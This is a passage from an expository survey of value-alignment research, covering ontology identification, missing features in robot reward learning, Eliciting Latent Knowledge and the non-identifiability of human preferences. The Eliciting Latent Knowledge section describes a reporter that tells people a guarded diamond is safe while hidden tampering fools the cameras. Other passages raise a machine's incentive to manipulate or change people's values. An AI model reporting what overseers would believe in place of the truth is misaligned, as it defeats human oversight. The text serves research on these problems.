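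Researchers have therefore returned to value of information. In *Value of Information* (2026), a language-model agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty for bothering the user, and asks the best question only if the result is positive. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from the instructions for long tasks and measures how much an agent's performance improves per question, so an agent gets no credit for asking about things that make no difference. Both approaches assume that an answer would resolve the ambiguity, but questions about what a person would do cannot resolve every ambiguity about what they value, however many the agent asks.

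## Finding human concepts in a machine's model of the world

People answer a machine's questions in terms of things such as brains, friends and diamonds. The machine can use an answer only if it can find those things in its own model of the world. MIRI called this task ontology identification, because an ontology is the set of basic objects and properties that a model describes.

### Diamonds without atoms

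Soares illustrated the problem using the example of a machine that has one simple goal, to produce diamond. Its programmers think of physics in terms of atoms, so they label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They also write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model. Later the machine adopts a better theory, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so every outcome scores zero.

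The machine would keep acting. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 99.9% and the old physics 0.1%. Under the new physics, a working diamond press is worth nothing, because the tool doesn't count what the press makes. Searching for places that might contain indivisible carbon atoms is worth something if the old physics is true, so the machine puts all its effort into the search.

A chemist would see at once that a carbon atom is an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Soares wanted the machine to work this out for itself. One idea was to keep the labelled examples and have the machine use them to infer again what the labels referred to whenever it improved its model. He thought this was promising but a long way from a usable method. He also expected this to require a better understanding of models with several levels of description, since people rarely think about their surroundings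 atom by atom.

### Translating a goal into a new model

Soares credits the problem to Peter de Blanc of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, as MIRI was then called. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers defining goals in terms of sense data, which keep the same form when the machine's model changes. He rejects this because people care about the world, and any signal the machine receives is only a proxy for it. He instead proposes translating the goal into the new model.

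His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. In each state, the model predicts what the agent will sense and where each action will lead. When the agent adopts a new model, the method translates its utility function from the states of the old model to those of the new one.

1. Choose a map from each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a second map in the other direction.
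2. Test the maps on actions. Translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
3. Test them on sense data. The old model should predict the same observations for the translated state as the new model does for the original.
4. Run both tests in the opposite direction too, and add up the errors, measured by KL divergence.
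5. Make small changes to the maps, keeping those that reduce the total error, until no change helps.
6. Value each new state at the average utility of the old states it maps to.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five. The table gives the best map from ten runs of the search, with probabilities rounded. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing in the third of the four cells.

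| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent keeps its original goal and walks to the new right-hand end. The maps can't be perfect, because four cells can't reproduce the behaviour of five. The translation correctly predicts that a step right from cell 4 leads to cell 5, but for a step right from cell 2 it gives the correct answer, cell 3, only a 28% chance and cell 4 a 72% chance.

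The other goal is harder to judge. A programmer who wrote "stand in the third cell" may have meant the third from the left or the one next to the right-hand end, which were the same cell in the old model but are different cells in the new one. The method picks the cell next to the end because that fits the structure of the two models, without any information about what the programmer wanted.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped others would improve on it. It takes too much computation for large models, and it doesn't cover continuous models or an agent that gets new sensors. It could not come close to handling a model of physics detailed enough to contain diamonds.

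### Features that designers write by hand

Reward learning researchers mostly avoided the question. When they write an IRL reward as R(s) = θ · φ(s), the designer supplies the feature map φ in advance and the robot learns only the weights θ. Like de Blanc's translation, φ takes a state in the machine's terms and returns quantities that people care about.

In the robot arm experiments in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the state includes 27 numbers for the positions of the robot's joints and the objects around it. One feature is closeness to a laptop, which the researchers define as 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between the robot's hand and the laptop, or zero if the hand is further away than that. To write this formula, they had to decide that laptops matter, that height doesn't, and that closeness stops mattering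 beyond 30 centimetres. If engineers replaced the position readings with camera images, the formula would no longer have the inputs it needs and they would have to write another, so they would be solving the ontology problem themselves each time it came up.

The robot can go wrong whenever the list leaves something out. Suppose a person minds a hot cup passing close to their body, with a penalty of 2, but doesn't mind it passing over their laptop. The laptop is right in front of them, so the short route passes both. A detour avoids both but carries a penalty of 1 for the extra time. With β at 1, the person guides the robot along the detour 73% of the time.

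The robot's only features are the length of the route and its closeness to the laptop. Choosing the detour 73% of the time implies that it is better by 1. The detour's extra length carries a penalty of 1, so the robot concludes that passing the laptop carries a penalty of 2. This predicts the person's choices perfectly. Then someone moves the laptop so that the detour passes it and the short route doesn't. The robot assigns a penalty of 0 to the short route and 3 to the detour, so it takes the short route and carries the coffee past the person's body. More demonstrations with the laptop in its old place would only have made the robot more confident in its estimate.

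Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, saw this happen with real people. They asked 12 participants to guide a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table while keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot's model included efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop, but not distance from people. From one starting position, some participants' routes also happened to avoid the laptop. When this happened, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop.

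### Noticing that no reward function fits

In the same study, Bobu and colleagues tested a way for the robot to notice that its list of features is incomplete. IRL usually fixes β, the assumed reliability of the person, but they had the robot estimate it along with θ. If a person takes a route that every θ rates as poor, a high β makes the route almost impossible under all of them, while a β near zero makes it as likely as any other. The robot therefore ends up with a low β for every θ, which is a sign that the person cares about something the robot has no feature for. Doubling θ and halving β gives identical predictions, so they fixed the length of θ to make the values of β comparable.

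When participants avoided the laptop, which the robot's model included, ten of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right θ with high confidence. When they avoided their own bodies from a starting position where the laptop could not explain their motion, the robot had low confidence in every θ. Where the laptop could also explain the motion, combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence because some people had taken a short route near the laptop, but the result still slightly favored the laptop explanation.

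The robot could also mistake an unfamiliar style for a missing feature. The best way to keep a cup close to the table, according to its formula, is to lower it to table height immediately and then move across. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise, but the robot recovered the right θ from all 12 demonstrations together.

For physical corrections, the robot compares the person's push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Its estimate of β is proportional to

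1 / (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²).

Suppose a person twists the cup upright with a push of strength 5 and accidentally lowers it a little. A push of strength 1 could have lowered it as much, so the difference in squared strength is 25 − 1 = 24. Someone who meant to lower the cup might have used a push of strength 1.2, for a difference of 0.44 and an estimate of β about 55 times as high. The robot therefore learns from the second push and mostly ignores the first.

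Another 12 people tried this method and the usual one, with a fixed β, on four tasks. Estimating β led to significantly lower regret when participants corrected something the robot had no feature for, and the methods performed equally well when it had the feature. Participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

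Bobu and colleagues identify a more basic limit. A robot with a richer set of candidate reward functions can explain almost any single input, so it will more often mistake a missing feature for slight noise. The warning sign is therefore weaker in more expressive models, including the very expressive ones that worried MIRI.

### Asking people for the missing feature

Once a robot detects that a feature is missing, it can ask a person to teach it. In the 2022 study, Bobu and colleagues had people teach a feature directly through "feature traces". To teach closeness to a laptop, a person holds the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value should fall steadily along the way, so each pair of positions provides a comparison. A trace with 31 positions, about the average, contains 465 pairs. A small neural network learns the feature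 from these pairs using the same formula that reward models use for preferences.

Experts could teach simple features with about four traces but needed more for complicated ones. Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, gave ten traces per feature in a simulator. Their features were less accurate than the experts' but far better than random ones. Bobu and colleagues also compared rewards built on such features with deep IRL, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from the raw state and demonstrations.

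| What people taught | Who taught the features | Result compared with deep IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Experts | More accurate reward |
| One missing feature | Novices, in simulation | More accurate reward |
| Two or three features from nothing | Experts | More accurate reward and better behaviour |
| One to three features from nothing | Novices, in simulation | No reliable advantage |

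The comparison put the novices at a disadvantage, because deep IRL learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. But the researchers told the novices which feature to teach, an advantage that real users would lack. Nobody tested whether people can teach a feature they care about but have never put into words. Bobu and colleagues doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

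The researchers still had to choose the network's inputs. Training on both positions and orientations worked poorly because the network learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, depending on the feature.

People can describe a feature more quickly in words. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to edit a robot's feature list and write the code for each new feature. If someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the program first adds a feature for distance from the laptop, then broadens it to all electronics, and finally removes features that seem irrelevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

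This program scored at least 0.91 on all seven simulated navigation tasks, where 0 was the worst route and 1 the best. A program that could only add features fell to 0.59 when the task called for a broader feature. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step gave scores between 0.64 and 0.99. Twelve people corrected a simulated arm and rated the full program better at understanding their intentions than versions that could only add features or only remove them.

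This is an advance on writing φ by hand because the robot can acquire a concept its designers never considered. But the program needs objects that are already described in words, so another system must first divide the world into objects such as laptops and bowls. It also relies on the language model's common sense, which its developers expect to fail for personal or unusual preferences.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for a different kind of gap, a feature whose weight is unclear. A feature that people care about should vary little across their demonstrations, so if a feature varies widely, the robot says it is unsure about it and asks for a demonstration. This recovered the reward better than random questions did, but the feature has to be on the robot's list already.

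### When a network learns the features

Deep IRL and the reward models behind chatbots don't use a written list of features. In a typical reward model, a neural network turns an answer into a long row of numbers, and a final layer takes their weighted sum. The formula is still θ · φ(s), but training now sets φ as well as θ, and nobody has stated what the numbers in φ stand for.

*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) points out that built-in structure helps only if it is correct, and that a robot with the wrong structure may misread what people tell it. A learned φ can include things no designer thought of, but designers can no longer read down the list and notice that distance from people is missing. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, call the resulting mismatch between the robot's representation and a person's "representation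 misalignment" and argue that researchers should work on it directly, separately from task performance.

The ontology also changes when engineers train a new network. Suppose the 137th number in a reward model tracks whether the operator's friend is safe, and has a weight of 20. In the new network, the 137th number will probably track something else, and a weight of 20 on it would make no sense. In practice, engineers train a new reward model on the stored comparisons, which is close to Soares's idea of working out again what the labels refer to. The new model reproduces the old judgements, but many different concepts could do that, and the comparisons alone don't determine which of them the new network will use.

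### Pointers to things that may not exist

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the goal as a "stable pointer" to what people value, meaning an indirect reference that a machine can follow without gaining a reason to tamper with those values. The machine has to identify humans in the world before it can learn what they want, but identifying them doesn't resolve Soares's worry that the machine would have an incentive to change their values.

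John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that explaining how values refer to things in the world is harder than explaining the values themselves. People value the happiness of strangers they will never meet, so their values depend on the actual state of the world and not just on what they see. But they care about people, trees and cars, not arrangements of molecules as such. People, trees and cars are latent variables, which a person infers from sense data using a model of the world. Some of the things a person infers may not exist. For example, a person may want ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy. If there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to this part of the person's values.

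If a machine uses a person's model of the world, it inherits the person's mistakes and will make bad predictions. If it uses its own model, the things the person cares about may not be defined there. This difficulty doesn't arise in CIRL because the problem is set up so that the human and the robot observe the same states and share one reward function over them.

Asking people to rank options doesn't remove the difficulty. If a machine shows them pictures of possible worlds, they will rank the worlds by what they notice. If it asks them to rank its actions instead, their model of the world may not include some of those actions, just as the model of someone in the Middle Ages didn't include genetic engineering. Wentworth doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different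 model would have reason to recognise them. He wants a general account of when a concept corresponds to something in the world, and to what.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), restates the problem for neural networks. Its example also involves a diamond, but here the diamond already exists and the machine has to guard it.

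An AI controls the sensors and machinery in a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the AI carries out the plan. The AI searches for plans whose predicted footage people will like. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture in front of the camera, while the footage still looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor's network must somehow represent the tampering.

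The obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the answers for simple plans they fully understand, and developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly for complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce.

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's knowledge into human concepts. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether that position is inside the vault.
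- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

On simple plans, people's beliefs are correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and training can't distinguish them. On a plan with hidden tampering, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. This is the same kind of mistake as the one about the laptop, because "the diamond is safe" and "a person would think the diamond is safe" are either both true or both false throughout the training data.

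Labelling errors also push training towards the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, the direct translator disagrees with 50 labels and the human simulator with none. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on always having more sensors than the AI can fool. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they find a plausible counterexample. The counterexample here shows that the simple method isn't guaranteed to work. They don't claim that training usually produces a human simulator, and how often the simple method would work in practice remains an open question.

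### Can ontology identification be automatic?

Some alignment researchers doubt that any automatic method could come with a guarantee. They begin with two modest requirements: the reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people cannot judge for themselves. Developers could then add the new cases to the training data, train another reporter, and repeat. If each round adds something, the process stops only when the reporters can answer every case.

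It would be surprising to get that much from a small set of factual answers, because unfamiliar cases force people to decide how to extend their concepts. Suppose a surgical robot can turn a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original. A reporter that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to treat mirror-imaging as a problem for dogs but not for diamonds, and that distinction depends on what people want from each. The training data contained nothing about what people want, so it isn't clear how the reporter could have learned it.

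Critics of this argument reply that a concept doesn't need to cover every case. The reporter could answer "ambiguous" when someone has ground the diamond to dust, and the AI could choose plans that leave the diamond clearly intact. Defenders respond that recognizing which cases are ambiguous also requires knowledge of people's values, since a person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would see nothing ambiguous about the dog.

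Neither side has a proof. The argument makes a guarantee for all possible cases look implausible, but it assumes that every round can add something. If progress stops after covering the cases where the question has a clear answer, the paradox disappears, and the reporter may still be very useful. For example, it could detect a stolen diamond even if it couldn't answer questions about mirror-image dogs.

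### Do networks learn human concepts anyway?

The problem would be much easier if networks came to use human concepts on their own. Wentworth's point about trees gives a reason to expect this for concepts that help with prediction. There is a further reason to expect it of language models, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote, and human concepts shape that text. The feature-editing program is consistent with this, since its language model could broaden "laptop" to "electronics" much as a person would.

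Recent work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, adds more direct evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many researchers had thought that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, which would make φ very hard to read, but Cammarata disputes this. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) also reports that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

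These findings are evidence against the pessimistic view that learned features are uninterpretable. If they hold for other models, engineers could inspect φ and perhaps notice that it has no feature for distance from people. In 2014, nobody had good reason to expect a machine's ontology to be this legible.

They don't show that the concepts are the right ones. A neuron can respond to a single clear concept that still differs slightly from what people mean, as closeness to the laptop did. Researchers name neurons by looking at examples that activate them, so a neuron for "diamond" and a neuron for "looks like a diamond to a person" could get the same name if every example shows a real diamond. The human simulator would also consist of human concepts, since it is a model of what people believe. To distinguish it from the direct translator, researchers need cases where people believe something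 false and the researchers know the truth.

The evidence also comes from networks that learned largely from human writing. A machine that discovered new physics, as Soares's diamond maker does, might form concepts that people have no name for. Its old concepts could survive alongside the new ones, as chemists kept "carbon" after learning about protons, but findings about the neurons of existing networks can't show whether they would. A readable φ would give engineers only the list of things a reward can depend on. They would still need θ, the weight people give to each, which IRL is meant to infer from what people do.

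## Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the values of an irrational person

Even with a complete and readable feature map, a machine would have to infer θ from what people do. Unlimited observations may not be enough, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour, a problem called non-identifiability. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, and some disappears once the machine has observed the person in several environments. But if the way the person's decisions go wrong is unknown, some ambiguity remains however much behaviour the machine observes.

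### Changes of scale

Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which policy is best. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone whose rewards for four states are 1, 2, 3 and 4 behaves exactly like someone whose rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The difference is like that between dollars and cents. Amin and Singh remove it by rescaling every reward function so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. This does no harm if a machine serves one person, but the scale would matter if the machine had to weigh one person's rewards against another's.

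### Different rewards, same behaviour

Substantively different reward functions can also have the same optimal policy. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to a square x. Perhaps only x has value, or perhaps another square on the route, y, has a little value too. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y has value, and the experimenter also learns roughly how much.

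An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will would need few experiments to learn an agent's values. The experimenter would first have the agent choose between pairs of states, as in a knockout tournament, until the best and worst states are known. The agent would then choose between each remaining state and a gamble on the best and worst ones, with the odds adjusted until it is nearly indifferent. Many of these choices fit into a single experiment, so measuring 1,000 states to a precision of 1% takes about 27 experiments. Without this freedom, the errors can be large. Amin and Singh simulated agents in grid mazes where the best square was worth 10, and even the best method that used only one maze misjudged the value of some square by more than 5.

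Observing an agent in any number of environments cannot rule out that it is completely indifferent, a case Ng and Russell had already encountered. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to succeed only with agents who care about something.

A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions cancel along any route, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state. In the sandwich example, suppose Φ is 10 on the lawn and 0 elsewhere. Stepping onto the lawn now adds 9 to the reward, and stepping off it a move later subtracts 10, which discounting reduces to 9. If the owner's true penalty for the lawn is 2, the shortcut is still worth 7 and the path 8.1, so the owner behaves as before.

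The two reward functions can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. Suppose the robot has learned the altered one and stores rewards by state and action, so that walking forward from the kitchen has a reward of 9 − 2 = 7. Someone then puts a fence in front of the lawn. The robot can now push against the fence and receive 7 on every move, for a discounted total of 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70, so it never delivers the sandwich. Under the true reward function, each push would have a reward of −2, and the robot would take the path.

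*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which reward functions are indistinguishable under each of the standard human models (optimal behaviour, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy). For all three, the ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine uses the inferred reward function in the environment where it learned it, but the paper shows that nobody can guarantee a safe transfer to a new environment.

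*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much of the reward function remains unknown under the maximum entropy model. With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities of the 4 actions in each state must sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers. The other 100 are free and correspond to the value of being in each state. For any choice of these values, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy. Behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of that benefit comes immediately and how much comes later.

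An observer can usually distinguish the true reward from an altered one by watching the same preferences under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Someone with a discount factor of 0.5 and the altered lawn reward would gain 9 by stepping onto the grass and lose only 5 by stepping off, so their behaviour could differ from that of someone with the true reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two suitable observations determine the reward function up to an additive constant. The scale is known because they assume that the observer knows how noisy the person's choices are. This method fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong one, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes. A known deadline can sometimes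 replace the second environment, because only the immediate reward and the final payoff matter on the last step.

Assistance games don't remove this ambiguity by themselves. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that CIRL considers only one environment, so the reward function can remain unidentified.

### When the person's rationality is unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the person turns a reward function into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It models a person as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's reasoning, including their biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both p and R from it.

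Any reward function fits any policy if we assume nothing about the planner p, which maps a person's reward function to their policy. To prove this, take any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be "follow π whatever the reward function is". Then p(R) = π. This holds even if a machine has the person's complete policy, including what they would do in situations they will never meet. More observations of behaviour can't help such a machine, since it can already predict them.

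The machine can't find a safe compromise either. Suppose it considers both R and its opposite, −R. Its regret under R is the best possible value minus the value it achieves, and its regret under −R is the value it achieves minus the worst possible value. The two regrets add up to the gap between best and worst, so one of them must be at least half the gap. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent with no reliable information about the reward has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function, whatever it does. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to people whose rationality is unknown.

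### A lost game of chess

Suppose a chess player captures an undefended knight. Later in the game, they could force checkmate in three moves, but they capture a pawn instead and go on to lose. Most observers would conclude that the player wants to win but doesn't look far ahead. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to this player, and all five pairs produce the same moves.

| Planner | Reward function | What a helper with this reward function would do |
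|---|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, but looks only one move ahead | +1 for winning, −1 for losing | Help the player win |
| Plays these moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the player makes, 0 for any other | Repeat the player's moves, mistakes included |
| Picks the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the player makes, 0 for any other | Make any other move |
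| Pursues the opposite of the reward, looking only one move ahead | −1 for winning, +1 for losing | Help the player lose |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three pairs in the middle degenerate. One describes a player with no preferences, another a player who never makes a mistake, and the third a player who always makes the worst possible move. The final pair reverses the sign of the reward function and then undoes the reversal in the planner, so this player wants to lose but picks the moves a short-sighted player would pick to win.

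Watching more games wouldn't show whether the player wants to win or lose. If the player studied tactics and started winning, they could still be someone who wants to lose and has become even worse at it.

### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Most of these explanations seem contrived, and scientists usually deal with that by preferring simpler hypotheses. This preference, known as Occam's razor, gets around many impossibility results of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

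A program that contains a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy. But turning the policy into a degenerate pair also takes very little extra code. Suppose the shortest program for the complete policy is a million bits long, and each of these conversions takes about 100 bits. Then no pair that fits can be much shorter than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need only about 1,000,100. The sign-flipped pair adds little more than two minus signs to the pair that most people would accept, so it is about as simple.

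These two results are theorems, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as ignoring an input, finding a maximum or reversing a sign never add more than a small constant to a program's length. No definition of a reasonable language is generally accepted, and how small the constant should be is a matter of judgement. This seems a minor weakness, because ordinary languages can express these operations in a few lines, and a language that made the right answer short would have to contain that answer already.

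Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it has to record how large each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people can change their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. A pair that fits someone's judgements would therefore have to include information about the person judging as well as the player.

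If the conjecture is true, Occam's razor favours the wrong answers. If it is false, the right pair is still at best as simple as the degenerate pairs and its own opposite, so Occam's razor can't identify it.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't exclude the player with no preferences, because that player's planner runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But another pair could meet this requirement by dividing the possible positions into two groups, putting the complexity into the planner for one group and into the reward function for the other.

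### Normative assumptions

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since the impossibility results apply to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they haven't learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that what ought to be cannot be derived from what is.

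Boltzmann rationality is a normative assumption, because it treats frequent choices as good ones and rare choices as mistakes. Soares wanted programmers to add explicit rules for extracting preferences from a model of the operator, and those rules would be normative assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why programmers would have to supply such rules. A machine can't learn them from the behaviour it needs them to interpret.

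Suppose a machine shows someone a manipulative advertisement and they buy the product. They may still be rational and now want the product, or they may want what they always wanted but have had their judgement overridden by the advertisement. Both explanations fit everything they do, and the second needs only a planner that is rational in ordinary situations and unreliable after manipulation. Even finding the right planner and reward function wouldn't remove the machine's incentive to interfere. If someone plays chess badly, a machine able to turn them into a perfect player would score better by their own reward function if it did so, whether or not they agreed. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

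An observer who could see how people think would have more evidence about their values. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one possible hand can beat. Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his manner that he will. She makes the same move in both cases, but an observer with access to her thoughts could tell them apart because the calculations differ. The observer would first have to work out which parts of her brain represent cards, Bob and winning, which is again a problem of ontology identification.

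### Can psychology supply the assumptions?

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Christiano had already reached a similar conclusion without the theorems. In the "easy" problem, the machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

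Christiano still thought that inferring goals, as IRL does, was a particularly promising approach to AI safety, and that it already worked in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. It can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The difficulty comes when a machine has to do better than people, because a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows it to imitate that person, mistakes included. To improve on people, it must identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so for Christiano the model of errors is "the main affair".

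Cognitive science is an obvious place to look for a model of a person's irrationality. Psychologists have documented many systematic biases, and researchers have built IRL algorithms for several of them, including short-sightedness, risk aversion and false beliefs about what actions will do. A known bias can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with a dangerous hole near two rewards. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which one that is. An optimist heads for the reward they prefer despite the hole, which reveals their preference to anyone who knows they are an optimist.

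This reply has some force, since research on biases gives designers much better starting assumptions than they could invent themselves. But psychologists also made assumptions about what people wanted in order to identify the biases. When a student allows two weeks for a paper and misses a deadline a month away, they call it a planning fallacy because they assume the student wanted to finish on time. Christiano also doubted that describing human errors would be any easier than modelling human behaviour completely. He thought cognitive science might eventually solve the problem, but was more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

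### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

A machine could instead learn a person's biases from tasks where the person's goals are already known, then apply what it learns to other tasks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using 12 simulated people moving around small grids. Of the first six, one was rational, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about risk, one was underconfident about it, and two were tempted by nearby rewards in different ways. The other six had the same habits but also made random mistakes.

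To avoid the impossibility result, the program assumed that people plan in the same way in similar environments. That assumption alone doesn't exclude the sign-flipped pair, so one version also learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, and another began with a model of a rational planner and adjusted it to fit the data. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn, on average, by following the inferred reward function.

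| Model of the simulated person | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be rational | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the impossibility result. When the walls moved but the rewards stayed the same, the version in that row predicted 72% of the rational person's actions, compared with 62–64% for the two versions that made a further assumption. A developer who judged the models by their predictions would therefore pick this one, even though what it had inferred about the person's goals was almost worthless.

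Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successful versions, which used a neural network that could only approximate planning. For the rational person, an exact planning algorithm earned 98% of the maximum, while the network trained on known rewards earned 87%. They concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. Their detailed results support that conclusion mainly for people who make no random mistakes. The exact algorithm earned less than 9% with two of the people who do make random mistakes, and it averaged 71.9% over all 12 people, well below either successful version.

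The method still needs someone to specify what people want in the known tasks. This is usually uncontroversial in a game or a laboratory, as it was when Laidlaw and colleagues gave their Minecraft players a plan to build. Applying the results elsewhere is more doubtful. Shah and colleagues note that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and the tasks where everyone agrees on the goal may be unlike those where a machine most needs to learn it.

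### Asking people what they want

Asking the chess player what they wanted does not solve the problem, because speech is part of behaviour and the impossibility result covers it too. A player who wanted to lose, and who always said the opposite of what they wanted, would also say, "I wanted to win." To use the statement as evidence, the machine has to assume that people are usually sincere and know roughly what they want.

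This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and hardly anyone would reject it for a question about chess. It is less secure for the questions MIRI worried about. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people notice biases in others more readily than in themselves. A machine that believed every statement would have to choose between the conflicting answers someone gave on different days.

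The theorem proves that a machine needs some normative assumption, and that more data and better predictions will not remove this need. But a weak and widely shared assumption may be enough for many purposes, which leaves much room for practical progress.

### What imperfect people can reveal

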